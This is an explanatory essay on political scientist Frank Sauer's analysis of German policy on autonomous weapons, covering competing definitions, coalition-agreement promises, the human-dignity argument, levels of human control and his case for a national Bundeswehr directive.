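# Frank Sauer on Germany's policy toward autonomous weapons and military AI

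## What Germany promised to ban, and how Sauer defines an autonomous weapon

Frank Sauer is a German political scientist who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence and robotics. The host of the podcast AI and You introduced him as head of research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight and senior research fellow at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. His early work dealt with nuclear terrorism and deterrence. According to his *List of Publications*, he turned to armed drones in 2012, and since 2014 he has often written about weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. He criticises German policy and also advises the people who make it. In November 2019 he gave written evidence to the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control, and in 2025 he co-wrote a national assessment of climate risks for the defence ministry and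 the Foreign Office.

Several German institutions shape the policy. The parties that form a government write a coalition agreement, which sets out political aims but is not legally binding. The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) decides what the Bundeswehr develops and buys, and the Foreign Office speaks for Germany in arms control talks. The Bundestag, the parliament, holds hearings and votes on motions. In 2020 it rejected three opposition initiatives for a binding ban (Rubner 2020, *Diplomats vs. Robots*). The BMVg and the Foreign Office do not always agree, and Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) suspected in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that their differences helped explain why Germany still had no national position.

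States have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, cites the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, who complained that the last hours of bargaining had weakened the definition of an autonomous weapon. Two months later Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had still failed to achieve either a ban or a convention on AI in weapons. The definition of an autonomous weapon has been in dispute throughout the talks, and how much a state's promise to ban such weapons means depends on how that state defines them.

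### A definition by function

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, a short working paper for the Federal Academy for Security Policy, Sauer (2018) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, uses software to complete the attack cycle without human control or supervision. Military planners divide this cycle into finding an object, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it as a target, engaging it and assessing the result. Selecting the target and attacking it matter most legally and morally. Sauer calls these two steps the "critical functions", a term he takes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He sees much less reason to worry about machines that only perform earlier steps, such as navigating or sorting images.

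Sauer's definition does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. In an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, he called image recognition systems "competent, but not intelligent". They can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly on inputs for which nobody has optimised them. A weapon needs only this kind of competence to select and attack targets. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself in hitting a target), searches for air defence radars and attacks them on its own. The Patriot air defence system, which the Bundeswehr operates, can also select and engage targets by itself. Sauer counts both as fully autonomous in function, although few people would now call their technology AI.

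From this he draws the paper's main conclusion, that autonomous weapons are not a separate category of weapon.

1. Whether a weapon acts autonomously depends on who or what performs the critical functions.
2. The same hardware can perform them with or without a person. Engineers can refit old weapons, and new remotely controlled ones will almost certainly offer autonomy as an option. The software may even sit across a swarm and in no single weapon.
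3. So nobody will be able to tell from the weapon itself how autonomous it is.
4. Therefore a list of features that sorts weapons into "autonomous" and "non-autonomous" will sort them badly.

Sauer's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which seems sound. He concludes that regulators should examine a military practice, namely when and how far a machine takes over from a person, and with what consequences. In a statement for the Bundestag, Anja Dahlmann gave a further reason to define autonomous weapons by function. Dahlmann said that such a definition does not have to be based on the current state of technology or on predictions about its future, and that it avoids the philosophically loaded step of ascribing autonomy to machines.

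Sauer would not ban every weapon that meets his definition of full autonomy. The definition could be criticised as too broad because it includes Patriot, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would seem to remove a defence that hardly anyone objects to. But he would still allow automatic defence against shells and missiles, because it protects people, destroys inanimate objects and has caused no serious legal or ethical trouble in decades of use. He is alarmed when the same functions are used against tanks, aircraft or infantry, with people in or among the targets.

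Sauer argues that no one can see from the outside how autonomous a weapon is, yet he also asks Germany to work for a binding ban in the CCW that states can verify. If a switch in the software determines how autonomous a weapon is, an inspector learns little by looking at it. The paper offers no method of inspection. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, Altmann (2019) suggests that armed forces could keep secure records of the control data from each remotely guided attack, so that they could later prove a person had directed it. This would at least fit Sauer's approach, since it checks how the weapon is used rather than its hardware.

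### The Brimstone missile

The British missile Brimstone, which aircraft fire mainly at vehicles, is a convenient test of the definition because it may or may not meet it, depending on its mode. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA (2025), lists three modes: laser guidance for static targets, laser and radar together for fast targets in cluttered surroundings, and a "fire-and-forget" mode for attacking several targets at once.

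The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes two modes of the basic Brimstone missile. In direct mode, the pilot designates the target before releasing the weapon. In indirect mode, the target lies beyond the aircraft's line of sight, so the crew programs a search area, the "kill box", and fires. The missile then images the area with its radar, uses recognition software to evaluate the images, locks on to a vehicle and strikes it. No person has selected that vehicle, so by Sauer's definition Brimstone is autonomous in this mode. It is not autonomous under laser guidance, although the airframe and warhead are the same. The combined mode is presumably not autonomous either, as long as a person holds the laser on the vehicle.

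In the second case, the crew did select the box, the moment and the kind of object, and if they knew that only enemy tanks stood there, they knew roughly what would happen. This bears on whether they kept enough control, which is a different question from who performed the critical functions. An arrangement in which a person must approve each attack beforehand, known as a "human in the loop", settles both questions at once, whereas with a kill box they have to be answered separately.

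Sauer's definition has changed. The 2018 paper treats a fully autonomous weapon as one that is beyond human control when it selects and engages targets. His 2023 essay, *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, defines autonomy as handing over the critical functions to a machine. His example is a frigate that defends itself automatically against incoming missiles while its crew still exercises effective control. Under the later definition, a weapon can therefore be both autonomous and under human control. This matters for reading the coalition agreements, because the German promises concern weapons outside human control.

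### The defence ministry's definition

The defence ministry drew up its own definition of LAWS in 2014. It was still valid in 2019, when Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, quoted it to the Bundestag. The ministry's AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), repeats it almost word for word in a footnote and adds that the Foreign Office had a part in it. A weapon must meet all of these conditions to count as a LAWS:

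- Its main purpose is to use lethal force against persons alone.
- It perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation and decides, all without any human influence or control.
- It acts rationally, evaluates what happened and learns from it.

Germany went further at the Geneva talks in April 2018. According to Altmann, its statement called the ability to learn and to develop "self-awareness" indispensable for calling a weapon autonomous. He replied that machines are far from self-awareness in the proper sense, so the definition postpones the arrival of LAWS indefinitely. Meanwhile, weapons that select and attack targets but cannot learn could enter service within five to ten years.

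The table shows how both definitions apply to the weapons discussed so far and to three other cases. One is the sea mine, included because Sauer notes that certain mines may fall under a functional definition.

| Weapon | What selects and attacks the target | Autonomous by Sauer's definition | LAWS by the ministry's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | The operator | No | No |
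| Brimstone, laser guidance | The pilot selects | No | No |
| Brimstone, fire-and-forget | The missile, within the kill box | Yes | No: it attacks vehicles |
| Harpy | The drone, over a set area | Yes | No: it attacks radars |
| Patriot, automatic operation | The system | Yes | No: it is an air defence weapon |
| Certain sea mines | The mine | Possibly | No: they attack ships |
| Imagined drone that hunts soldiers by body shape, with fixed software | The drone | Yes | No: it does not learn |

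Most of the entries in the last column fail at the first condition. A tank or a ship is an object, and a weapon built to destroy it does not exist to use force "against persons alone", even if a crew sits inside. The imagined drone is the most telling case. It seeks out human beings and kills them without anyone's approval, which is roughly what the public pictures when it hears of killer robots, and the ministry's wording leaves it out because its software stays as the programmers left it. (It arguably fails the second condition too, as somebody has to choose where to launch it.)

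It is now possible to see why a promise to ban LAWS costs so little under this definition.

1. Germany promises to seek a ban on LAWS in the ministry's sense.
2. A weapon is a LAWS in that sense only if it meets every condition at once.
3. The Bundeswehr has no such weapon and would not want one.
4. So Germany could accept the ban without giving up anything it has or wants.

Sauer's own testimony supports the third premise. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, Sauer (2019) told the Bundestag subcommittee that armed forces like the Bundeswehr would not use weapons that write new rules for themselves and behave unpredictably. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do. He also objected to the vocabulary of the 2014 concept, writing that only people, not machines, "judge" situations or "act", and that this will remain so. If he is right, the definition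 describes something that cannot exist, and Germany would give up even less by banning it.

The first premise is the weakest. A coalition agreement does not have to use a ministry's definition, and the 2018 sentence does not use the word "lethal". But German diplomats did read the promise narrowly in Geneva. In the statement that Altmann quotes, Germany rejected weapons designed primarily to harm people and to operate completely independently of human control.

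A ban on learning machines that hunt people would still rule out something, and states are most willing to sign agreements that demand little of them. But it would miss the most readily available weapons, which Altmann regards as the ones that threaten the law of armed conflict and military stability.

### Reasons for a narrow definition

In its 2026 concept, the ministry complains that people often wrongly equate the Bundeswehr's use of AI with LAWS in public debate, and says it wants to correct the misunderstanding. This partly justifies a narrow definition of LAWS, since most military AI has nothing to do with killing and a narrow definition keeps maintenance software and data analysis free of the stigma. Sauer's definition would do this equally well, however, because such software performs neither of the critical functions. The ministry's definition also excludes Harpy, and the wish to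 avoid confusion with such software does not explain that exclusion.

A better reason appears in the 2014 material. The ministry contrasted LAWS with "fully automatic" or highly automated systems, which work from a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs, do not set their own tasks and behave in a largely predictable way. The reasoning seems to be that whoever switches on a predictable machine has in effect already made the decision, so human control is never lost. Altmann answered that complex software is brittle and is used in surroundings nobody has specified in advance. Sauer answered that engineers can draw no sharp line between automatic and autonomous. Neither reply fully refutes the idea. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles is more predictable than a drone over a town, and Sauer himself relies on this difference when he defends existing air defence. But predictability comes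 in degrees and depends on the place of use as much as on the machine, so it is worth assessing for each deployment but is a poor boundary for a definition.

The ministry's narrow definition also has the practical advantage of excluding short-range defence systems with an automatic mode from the start. Altmann concedes that under a functional definition, any ban would need explicit exceptions for these systems. Negotiators would have to argue over each exception.

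### Four coalition agreements

The promises began in 2013. Sauer's 2018 paper says that in the coalition agreements of both 2013 and 2018, Germany "unequivocally rejects" fully autonomous weapons and demands an international ban. The 2018 agreement, between the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), has two short sentences on these weapons. In the English version of Sauer's paper, the first reads: "We reject autonomous weapon systems that are not under human control." The second states the aim of a worldwide ban. The German original of the paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften* (2018), gives the verb as *ächten*, which is softer than "ban". It can mean to outlaw, but also to condemn, and Rubner translates it as "condemn".

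"Unequivocally" is generous, because the parties rejected only autonomous weapons that are not under human control and left open what control requires. Readers could disagree about whether a pilot who sets a kill box controls the missile, and both sides could cite the agreement. In 2019 the Berlin research institute SWP supported the call for a ban and asked the government to explain what it understood by the term, perhaps in a defence ministry strategy paper.

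Sauer criticized Germany more sharply for how it acted on the promise. In 2018, 26 states in the CCW were demanding a legal prohibition of autonomous weapons, but Germany was not. It worked with France on a non-binding political declaration as a middle way between an immediate ban and no progress. Sauer saw some merit in this but warned that other states might refuse to go any further than the declaration. A year later he told the Bundestag subcommittee that Foreign Minister Heiko Maas kept calling for worldwide limits while German diplomats in Geneva were not asking for a new binding instrument. He said Germany should bring its conduct closer to its rhetoric, for instance by proposing a concrete text. Altmann noticed the same gap. Maas had asked the UN General Assembly in 2018 to support "our initiative" to outlaw such weapons, and Altmann could not tell which initiative he meant.

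Rubner defends the German course. Governments accept soft law more easily because it does not bind them permanently, and it can lead to a treaty later. A ban may change little if the major military powers stay out of it. By 2020, 110 states had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the main producers and users had not. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a declaration, but it does not fully answer Sauer's objection, because he had not asked Germany to give up on the major powers. He wanted it to state its goal openly inside the CCW and press for real negotiations.

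The 2021 coalition agreement narrowed the promise. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues quote its commitment to promote the outlawing of "lethal autonomous weapons systems that are completely beyond the control of humans". The words "lethal" and "completely" were not in the 2018 version. Because of "completely", even slight human influence may be enough to exclude a weapon from the promise, which brings the coalition's language close to the ministry's. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues object to "lethal", arguing that non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones.

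In the same year, Germany backed a French proposal in Geneva that distinguishes two kinds of autonomous weapons. It would ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention and can also change their own strategic mission. It would regulate partially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets within limits that human operators set. Harpy, and Brimstone in its fire-and-forget mode, seem to belong to the second group. This improves on the ministry's definition, which leaves them out of the discussion altogether, but the ban would still cover almost no existing weapons. China wants a similarly narrow definition, limited to systems that can change or expand their mission, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues therefore doubt that it really intends to accept regulation. One could raise the same doubt about the ban that Germany and France propose, but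 not about their rules for partially autonomous weapons.

Sauer commented on the 2021 agreement only as part of a series. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that the last three agreements rejected weapons outside human control in brief passages or single sentences. His tone had softened since 2019, and he now granted that the promises had shaped Germany's diplomacy, since its governments had worked with France for years towards prohibitions and obligations. He also rejected defining autonomous weapons by lethality or the capacity to learn, because no regulator could apply such definitions in practice. He cited the agreements as one argument for national rules on weapon autonomy, which Germany still lacked.

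When the CDU/CSU and SPD again formed a coalition in 2025, their agreement promised to clear the way for modern military technology, including artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, "also combat-capable" ones (dpa-AFX, 2025). This commits the government to acquiring such systems but does not settle how autonomous they may be, since a drone that a soldier steers from the ground is also unmanned and combat-capable. By September 2026, according to Eckert (2026) in *Autonome Waffen*, the government considered the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and was pressing for more latitude in the international talks.

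## The 2018 report: human dignity and human control as a test for Germany

In 2017 the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, set up a task force on new military technology, led by Sauer. His co-authors were the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. That year the group talked to officials from the Foreign Office and the defence ministry and to people from the arms industry. The foundation published their report, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in May 2018. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* makes a moral case for a ban, which Sauer's short working paper of the same year had not done in any detail, and specifies how much human control is enough.

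The subtitle calls the military use of AI a "litmus test" for Germany's new foreign and security policy. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to send troops abroad within systems such as the UN and NATO. Larger missions followed, especially in Afghanistan, and by the 2010s leading politicians were promising that Germany would act earlier and more decisively. The task force reasoned that the limits a country sets on its armed forces at such a moment show which values it means to keep. Autonomous weapons were the obvious test because the technology was new and Germany had no rules for it.

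Promising to ban weapons that nobody wants is too easy to be a test of a government's values. A published rule for the Bundeswehr would be a better test because it might forbid something commanders would like to have. But this test is based on the assumption that restraint is the value at stake, so a government that kept such weapons available to defend an ally would fail it, even though that government would also be acting on a value.

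### The argument from dignity

Amoroso and colleagues call human dignity the "Archimedean point" of the debate, the one fixed point when people disagree about law and politics. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it.
2. Every human being has this dignity, including enemy soldiers whom the Bundeswehr may lawfully kill.
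3. The state violates a person's dignity if it treats that person as a mere object.
4. A state that lets a machine decide whom to kill treats the victim as a mere object.
5. No good result, such as fewer dead civilians, can justify a violation of dignity.
6. Therefore the German state must not let machines decide whom to kill, however accurate they become.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim about machines in step 4, for which the authors give two reasons. The first is that a killing is arbitrary unless the killer has judged the case, and only a human being can appreciate what a life is worth. The second is that a victim can appeal to a soldier's humanity, perhaps in vain, but no appeal will change the rules a machine follows, which its programmers set or it derived from earlier data.

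The 2018 report cites the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* in support of the ban on treating people as objects. The court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judgment is good support for the view that the state may not trade lives against each other, but weaker support for the rest of the report's argument. The court limited its finding to cases with "innocent people on board", and enemy soldiers in combat are lawful targets. The law would also have left the order to the defence minister, so the passengers' dignity would have been violated by a human decision. The ruling therefore does not show that dignity requires a human decision.

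### Artillery, mines and the reply

It is hard to see why autonomous weapons would pose a special threat to human dignity if older weapons also disregard the person they kill. A gunner who shells a distant trench does not know whom he will kill, and nobody in the trench can plead with him. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. The philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop (2018), in *Autonomous weapon systems*, asks the same question about missiles, drones and air strikes and reports finding no satisfactory answer in the literature. Deane-Peter Baker (2018), in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, adds that the violation would often be invisible. Many weapons will work both by remote control and autonomously, so only the person who chose the mode will know whether the victim suffered this wrong. Baker grants that a hidden violation is still a violation, but the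 point is a difficulty for Sauer, who himself holds that nobody can tell from the outside how autonomous a weapon is.

Rosert and Sauer (2019) come closest to an answer in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, and Sauer respond to the objection that victims are just as dead whether a human or a machine killed them. They reply that the difference matters to the victim, whom the machine reduces to a data point and who loses the right to be recognised as human in death. They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing. Democracies already feel little of the political and financial burden of their wars. If their soldiers no longer have the killing on their conscience either, these societies may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

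They do not discuss artillery, and only part of their reply distinguishes it from autonomous weapons. What they say about the victim also applies to a soldier in a trench, whom the gunner knows only as a position on a map. If that violates the soldier's dignity, then so does much of modern warfare. Their point about society does separate the two cases somewhat, because the gunner chooses where and when to fire and has to live with the result. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a choice. Whether that choice weighs less on the officer is a psychological question that the article does not test.

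Mines are less of a problem for the argument. Nobody decides anything about the person who steps on one, and a defender of the argument can accept that mines violate dignity too. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) places anti-personnel mines at the low end of a spectrum of autonomy. Rosert and Sauer treat some naval and anti-vehicle mines, along with Patriot, as a grey area and say their concern is the spread of autonomous targeting to offensive uses. That is a sensible priority for a campaign, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm is unacceptable under any circumstances, which makes no exception for old weapons that do the same.

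The argument is therefore strongest if it requires that a person judged this particular attack on this particular target, whatever the weapon. It then rules out mines and some uses of autonomous weapons, but not most artillery fire. The boundary is not sharp, because how much a person has decided varies by degree.

### Why put dignity first?

Campaigners won the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Many of them make the same argument against autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer agree with it but see two faults in relying on it. Better technology could one day make it obsolete, and it implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are not harmed. They also expect an appeal to human dignity to persuade the public, and cite a 2018 YouGov survey in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed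 handing control of weapons in war to AI. Some critics find dignity too vague, but Rosert and Sauer answer that "civilian" and "proportionality" are also vague, and the law of war depends on both.

Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but would not make dignity the main argument for it. She notes that the Böll task force did not answer the published criticisms of the dignity argument. One critic, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, thinks civilians are more likely than soldiers to suffer a loss of dignity, since soldiers know what war involves. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, but that other weapons do too, so the dignity argument is best used together with other arguments.

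The dignity argument is also less independent of technology than Rosert and Sauer hope. Their objection to "mindless" machines that have no conception of what killing means is partly a claim about what machines can do. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, therefore wants critics to base the objection on machines' lack of consciousness, not on their inability to think. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) instead argues that a weapon shows basic respect for dignity if it acts just as a responsible combatant would. On that view, dignity is a standard of performance, and it is an open question whether a machine can meet it.

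### Law, responsibility and security

The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to spare people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Amoroso and colleagues thought that no machine would manage this in the foreseeable future. Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its signal but cannot tell whether the radar stands at a military site or on the roof of a school. A programmer also cannot fix in advance how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in destroying a given tank, because the commander has to weigh this again whenever the situation changes. Restricting autonomous weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas, would not solve the problem, because the duty to spare the wounded and those who surrender applies there too.

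Some of the report's 2018 judgements have aged badly. The task force argued, among other things, that nobody can write a definition of "civilian" precise enough for a computer. Today's AI models learn from examples and apply many concepts that no one has defined for them, so the missing definition is no longer a decisive obstacle. Whether a weapon could do this reliably in battle is a separate question. Sauer himself has become more cautious. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) wrote that technology could not yet make warfare more lawful but might eventually do so. He also put more weight on how easily such systems can be fooled. A few strips of tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car, and in war the enemy will be trying to mislead the weapon. Heller (2023) reported in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that armed forces had already made offensive use of weapons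 with a fully autonomous mode.

The argument about responsibility starts from the fact that even a good machine will sometimes do what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Programmers, buyers, commanders and operators all contributed to the attack, and each can blame the others. A criminal court normally needs proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to find if no one could foresee what the weapon would do. Amoroso and colleagues consider whether commanders could answer for a weapon as they do for their troops. They reject this because a commander can train and punish soldiers, and is liable only with effective control over them. Making the state or the manufacturer pay would not punish any individual. The argument is most convincing for unpredictable weapons. The better a commander can foresee what a weapon will do, the easier it is to hold that commander responsible,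 so progress that weakened the legal argument would weaken this one too.

The security argument, which draws on an earlier article by Sauer and Altmann, applies even if the machines work well. Autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal, and much of the technology comes from civilian industry. Swarms of cheap drones would give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and they might threaten nuclear forces. Two opposing systems could also drive each other into a fight before anyone has understood the situation. The report compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped to push many share prices down by nearly 6 per cent within minutes. States at war have no equivalent of the automatic trading halts and the supervisor that stock exchanges have. Sauer later cited a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which systems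 set to fully automatic reacted with force to an unforeseen situation, although the human players had not intended it.

Amoroso and colleagues concede that this kind of escalation can happen only if both sides have such weapons. The ease of copying them is a harder problem. It makes a ban seem urgent but also difficult to enforce, since the least scrupulous users will find the weapons easiest to build. They argue that counting weapons will not work here and that states need a shared norm of human control. Such a norm would restrain armies that care about their reputation, but it would do little about the terrorist groups the authors also fear.

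### Five levels of control

Officials often say that there will always be a human in the loop, which the task force found too vague because it might mean only that somebody pressed the start button. It therefore used a scale that Noel Sharkey had adapted from a ten-level 1978 scale unrelated to weapons.

| Level | Who does what | What Amoroso and colleagues think of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "human deliberates about a target before initiating any and every attack" | The ideal, to aim for whenever possible |
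| 2 | "software provides a list of targets and human chooses which to attack" | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to check the targets |
| 3 | "software selects target and human must approve before attack" | The minimum, but people tend to trust the machine too much |
| 4 | "software selects target and human has restricted time to veto" | Unacceptable |
| 5 | "software selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Unacceptable, with one exception for defence |

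The line runs between levels 3 and 4 because, if the human does nothing, the attack goes ahead at level 4 but not at level 3. A tired or doubtful operator who hesitates at level 4 therefore lets people die, although the law of war requires attackers to hold back when in doubt.

Amoroso and colleagues nevertheless report evidence against level 3. In an experiment on controlling Tomahawk missiles, operators who only had to approve the computer's choice did worse when the computer was wrong than operators who chose from a list. Long experience with Patriot supported the same conclusion. Amoroso and colleagues also recommend in general that a person deliberate about the target before each individual attack, which goes beyond level 3 and is how they describe level 1. One can reconcile this recommendation with level 3 by treating approval as the legal minimum and deliberation as what the approval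 should consist of. But then the minimum does not secure what the dignity argument requires, because an operator who approves every target without looking satisfies level 3 even though no one has judged the case.

### MANTIS and the exception

In 2018 the Bundeswehr had a gun system called MANTIS, which shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its crew reportedly had to approve every shot under normal operation, which is level 3. But MANTIS can also fire by itself, and an incoming shell leaves no time for a veto, so Amoroso and colleagues place it at level 5. They still consider it acceptable as a "sense and react to military objects" (SARMO) system. Such a system repeats a few preset actions from a fixed position, which may be on a ship, in orderly surroundings where civilians face little risk. It cannot set itself new goals. It is used only to defend against unmanned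 objects when time is short, and its design must prevent its use against people. Operators monitor it constantly and can shut it down.

MANTIS could also be used to fire back. To hit a shell, it has to calculate the trajectory, which also shows where the shell came from. Engineers could have the system send these coordinates to another weapon that attacks the location at once. The target would then be a place where there may be people, and every objection to autonomous weapons would apply. The attackers may have left, or they may have set up the mortar in a residential area and fired it by remote control. The 2018 report says the coordinates should go to a commander, who has to check whether there is a legitimate target, whether an attack is necessary and how much force is proportionate.

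The exception for SARMO systems fits the reasons for the rule better than it fits the wording. A mortar shell has no dignity and cannot surrender, and shooting it down kills nobody as long as the area is clear. But the rule demands human approval for attacks by all weapons, whatever they attack. A rule against machines that select targets with people in or near them would have banned the dangerous version of MANTIS and allowed the existing one. The broader rule has the advantage of making anyone who wants more autonomy justify it, but it is unclear about cases in between, such as a drone that hunts other drones. This drone attacks no one, but it is outside the SARMO list because it does not operate from a fixed position. It would therefore fall under the ban the report generally calls for, which covers all fully autonomous weapons except SARMO systems. But in the paragraph that introduces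 the recommendations, the proposed ban is limited to weapons directed at people or at objects with people inside, and so would not apply to the drone.

Sauer has since widened the exception. In 2021 he considered a frigate under attack by so many missiles, and possibly manned aircraft, that only automatic fire could save it. He wrote that endangering the pilots might then be acceptable in hindsight, provided that nobody had weighed lives against each other and deliberately chosen killing by algorithm. The 2018 list allows only targets without people, so it would have excluded this case. The change makes his position more realistic, but dignity no longer rules out every case in which a machine fires on a person.

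### What the task force asked of the government

Amoroso and colleagues addressed six recommendations to the German government:

1. Write a national policy on autonomy in weapons and publish it.
2. Adopt a simple definition of autonomous weapons that turns on selecting and attacking targets.
3. Make meaningful human control a legal requirement for all Bundeswehr weapons and allow no autonomy beyond level 3 in choosing targets.
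4. Keep studying how much human control future weapons need, and train soldiers for it.
5. Regulate the further use of SARMO systems by the strict conditions described above.
6. Continue and step up support for a binding international ban on fully autonomous weapons that states can verify.

Germany could carry out the first five on its own, and Sauer went on to campaign for the national policy for years. The sixth depends on other states, and its English and German wordings differ. In English, the ban would cover weapons with autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, which includes MANTIS unless the treaty exempts it. The German summary asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that are beyond human control (*der menschlichen Verfügungsgewalt entzogen*). That would allow MANTIS as long as its crew stays in control, and it is closer to what the coalition parties had promised.

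## Sauer's case for a national directive on weapon autonomy

The task force's first recommendation, a published national policy, became Sauer's main demand on the German government. He wanted a national directive, an official public document stating how the Bundeswehr may use autonomy in its weapons. In 2019 he asked for it alongside new efforts in Geneva, but in his 2023 essay for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung he put it first. States usually agree on a treaty and then write it into their own rules. Sauer thought it pointless to wait for a treaty because the Geneva talks required a consensus that had been out of reach even before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He argued that Germany should bind itself first, because having its own rules would make it more credible when recruiting other states.

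Germany had no directive on weapon autonomy. Adopting one could show that an army can work under such rules, though it would give Russia or the United States no reason to adopt similar ones.

### Advice to the Bundestag

On 6 November 2019 the Bundestag's Subcommittee on Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, part of the Foreign Affairs Committee, held a public hearing on LAWS. The subcommittee invited five experts, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2019): Sauer, Altmann, Anja Dahlmann and Marcel Dickow of the SWP, and Christian Mölling of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

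In his written statement, Sauer asked for a single guideline for the whole Bundeswehr that would specify when a person and when a machine controls each step of an attack, and to what extent. The ministry could borrow a five-level scale like the one the car industry uses for automated driving, and review the guideline regularly. Whenever the Bundeswehr itself starts an attack, people would have to decide on every engagement and answer for it. Self-protection would take precedence in extreme situations, such as a mass attack on a frigate, an example he used again in 2021. Germany could present the finished rules in Geneva as an example of good practice, and use them to seek a common position in the EU and matching doctrines in NATO. If France would not support a more ambitious text in Geneva, Germany should reconsider working with it on the subject.

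In SWP's *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also from 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow similarly recommended a national strategy for regulating LAWS.

A year later the Bundestag published *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a long technology assessment by Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl of its Office of Technology Assessment. It draws on three commissioned studies, one co-written by Altmann, one by a team from a Hamburg peace research institute, and one by two ethicists. Sauer wrote none of these, but his work is among the sources. Grünwald and Kehl suggest that Germany could set down its thinking on autonomous weapons in a national guideline document, citing the 2018 Böll report for the idea. They list it as one of several possible steps, without Sauer's urgency.

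According to his Metis institute profile, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, he has given expert testimony to parliament several times, and the 2019 hearing is one documented instance. The subcommittee returned to arms control at a hearing on 8 May 2023, for which Dahlmann (2023), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, again discussed what Germany could do about human control.

### The American and French examples

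Sauer's favourite comparison was with the United States. The Pentagon issued its directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, the directive gives guidelines for designing, developing and using such weapons and assigns duties to particular offices, from the defence secretary's staff to the combatant commands and the inspector general. A sentence in a coalition agreement does neither. France's defence ministry set up an ethics committee on weapon autonomy and adopted its report as national policy. Sauer wrote that Germany had nothing comparable. In 2022 he and Vanessa Vohs published an article titled *Germany Needs a National Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Sauer's publication list places in a series of views on Germany's National Security Strategy.

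Sauer thought the lack of a national directive caused several problems. Allies did not know what German forces would permit, which made it harder for their weapons and units to work with Germany's. Germany, France and Spain needed common standards for developing, testing, certifying and buying the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a combat aircraft project they were planning together. (Sauer sat on a working group on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS.) Critics in civil society, some of whose worries he considered well founded, had no official text to discuss. A country without a position of its own also carried less weight in Geneva. In Metis' *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), he and Julian Werner added that arms companies would plan their research better if they knew the political limits.

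This is plausible, but Sauer names no project that stalled because Germany lacked a directive. The FCAS engineers need three governments to agree on what the aircraft may do by itself. A German directive would make Germany's position clear to its partners, but if it were much stricter than the French text, it might also make agreement harder to reach.

Mölling had a different view from Sauer of how states gain influence in Geneva. In his statement for the 2019 hearing, *LAWS Verbotsprozess und sicherheitspolitische Implikationen*, Mölling (2019) pointed out that customary international law grows out of what states do, and that states with experience of a weapon may count for most in shaping it. Europe would then lose influence if it failed to develop the technology, even if it published good policy documents. The American and French examples don't show which of the two is right, because both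 countries have published rules and also build advanced weapons. A directive that permits some autonomy would let Germany do both.

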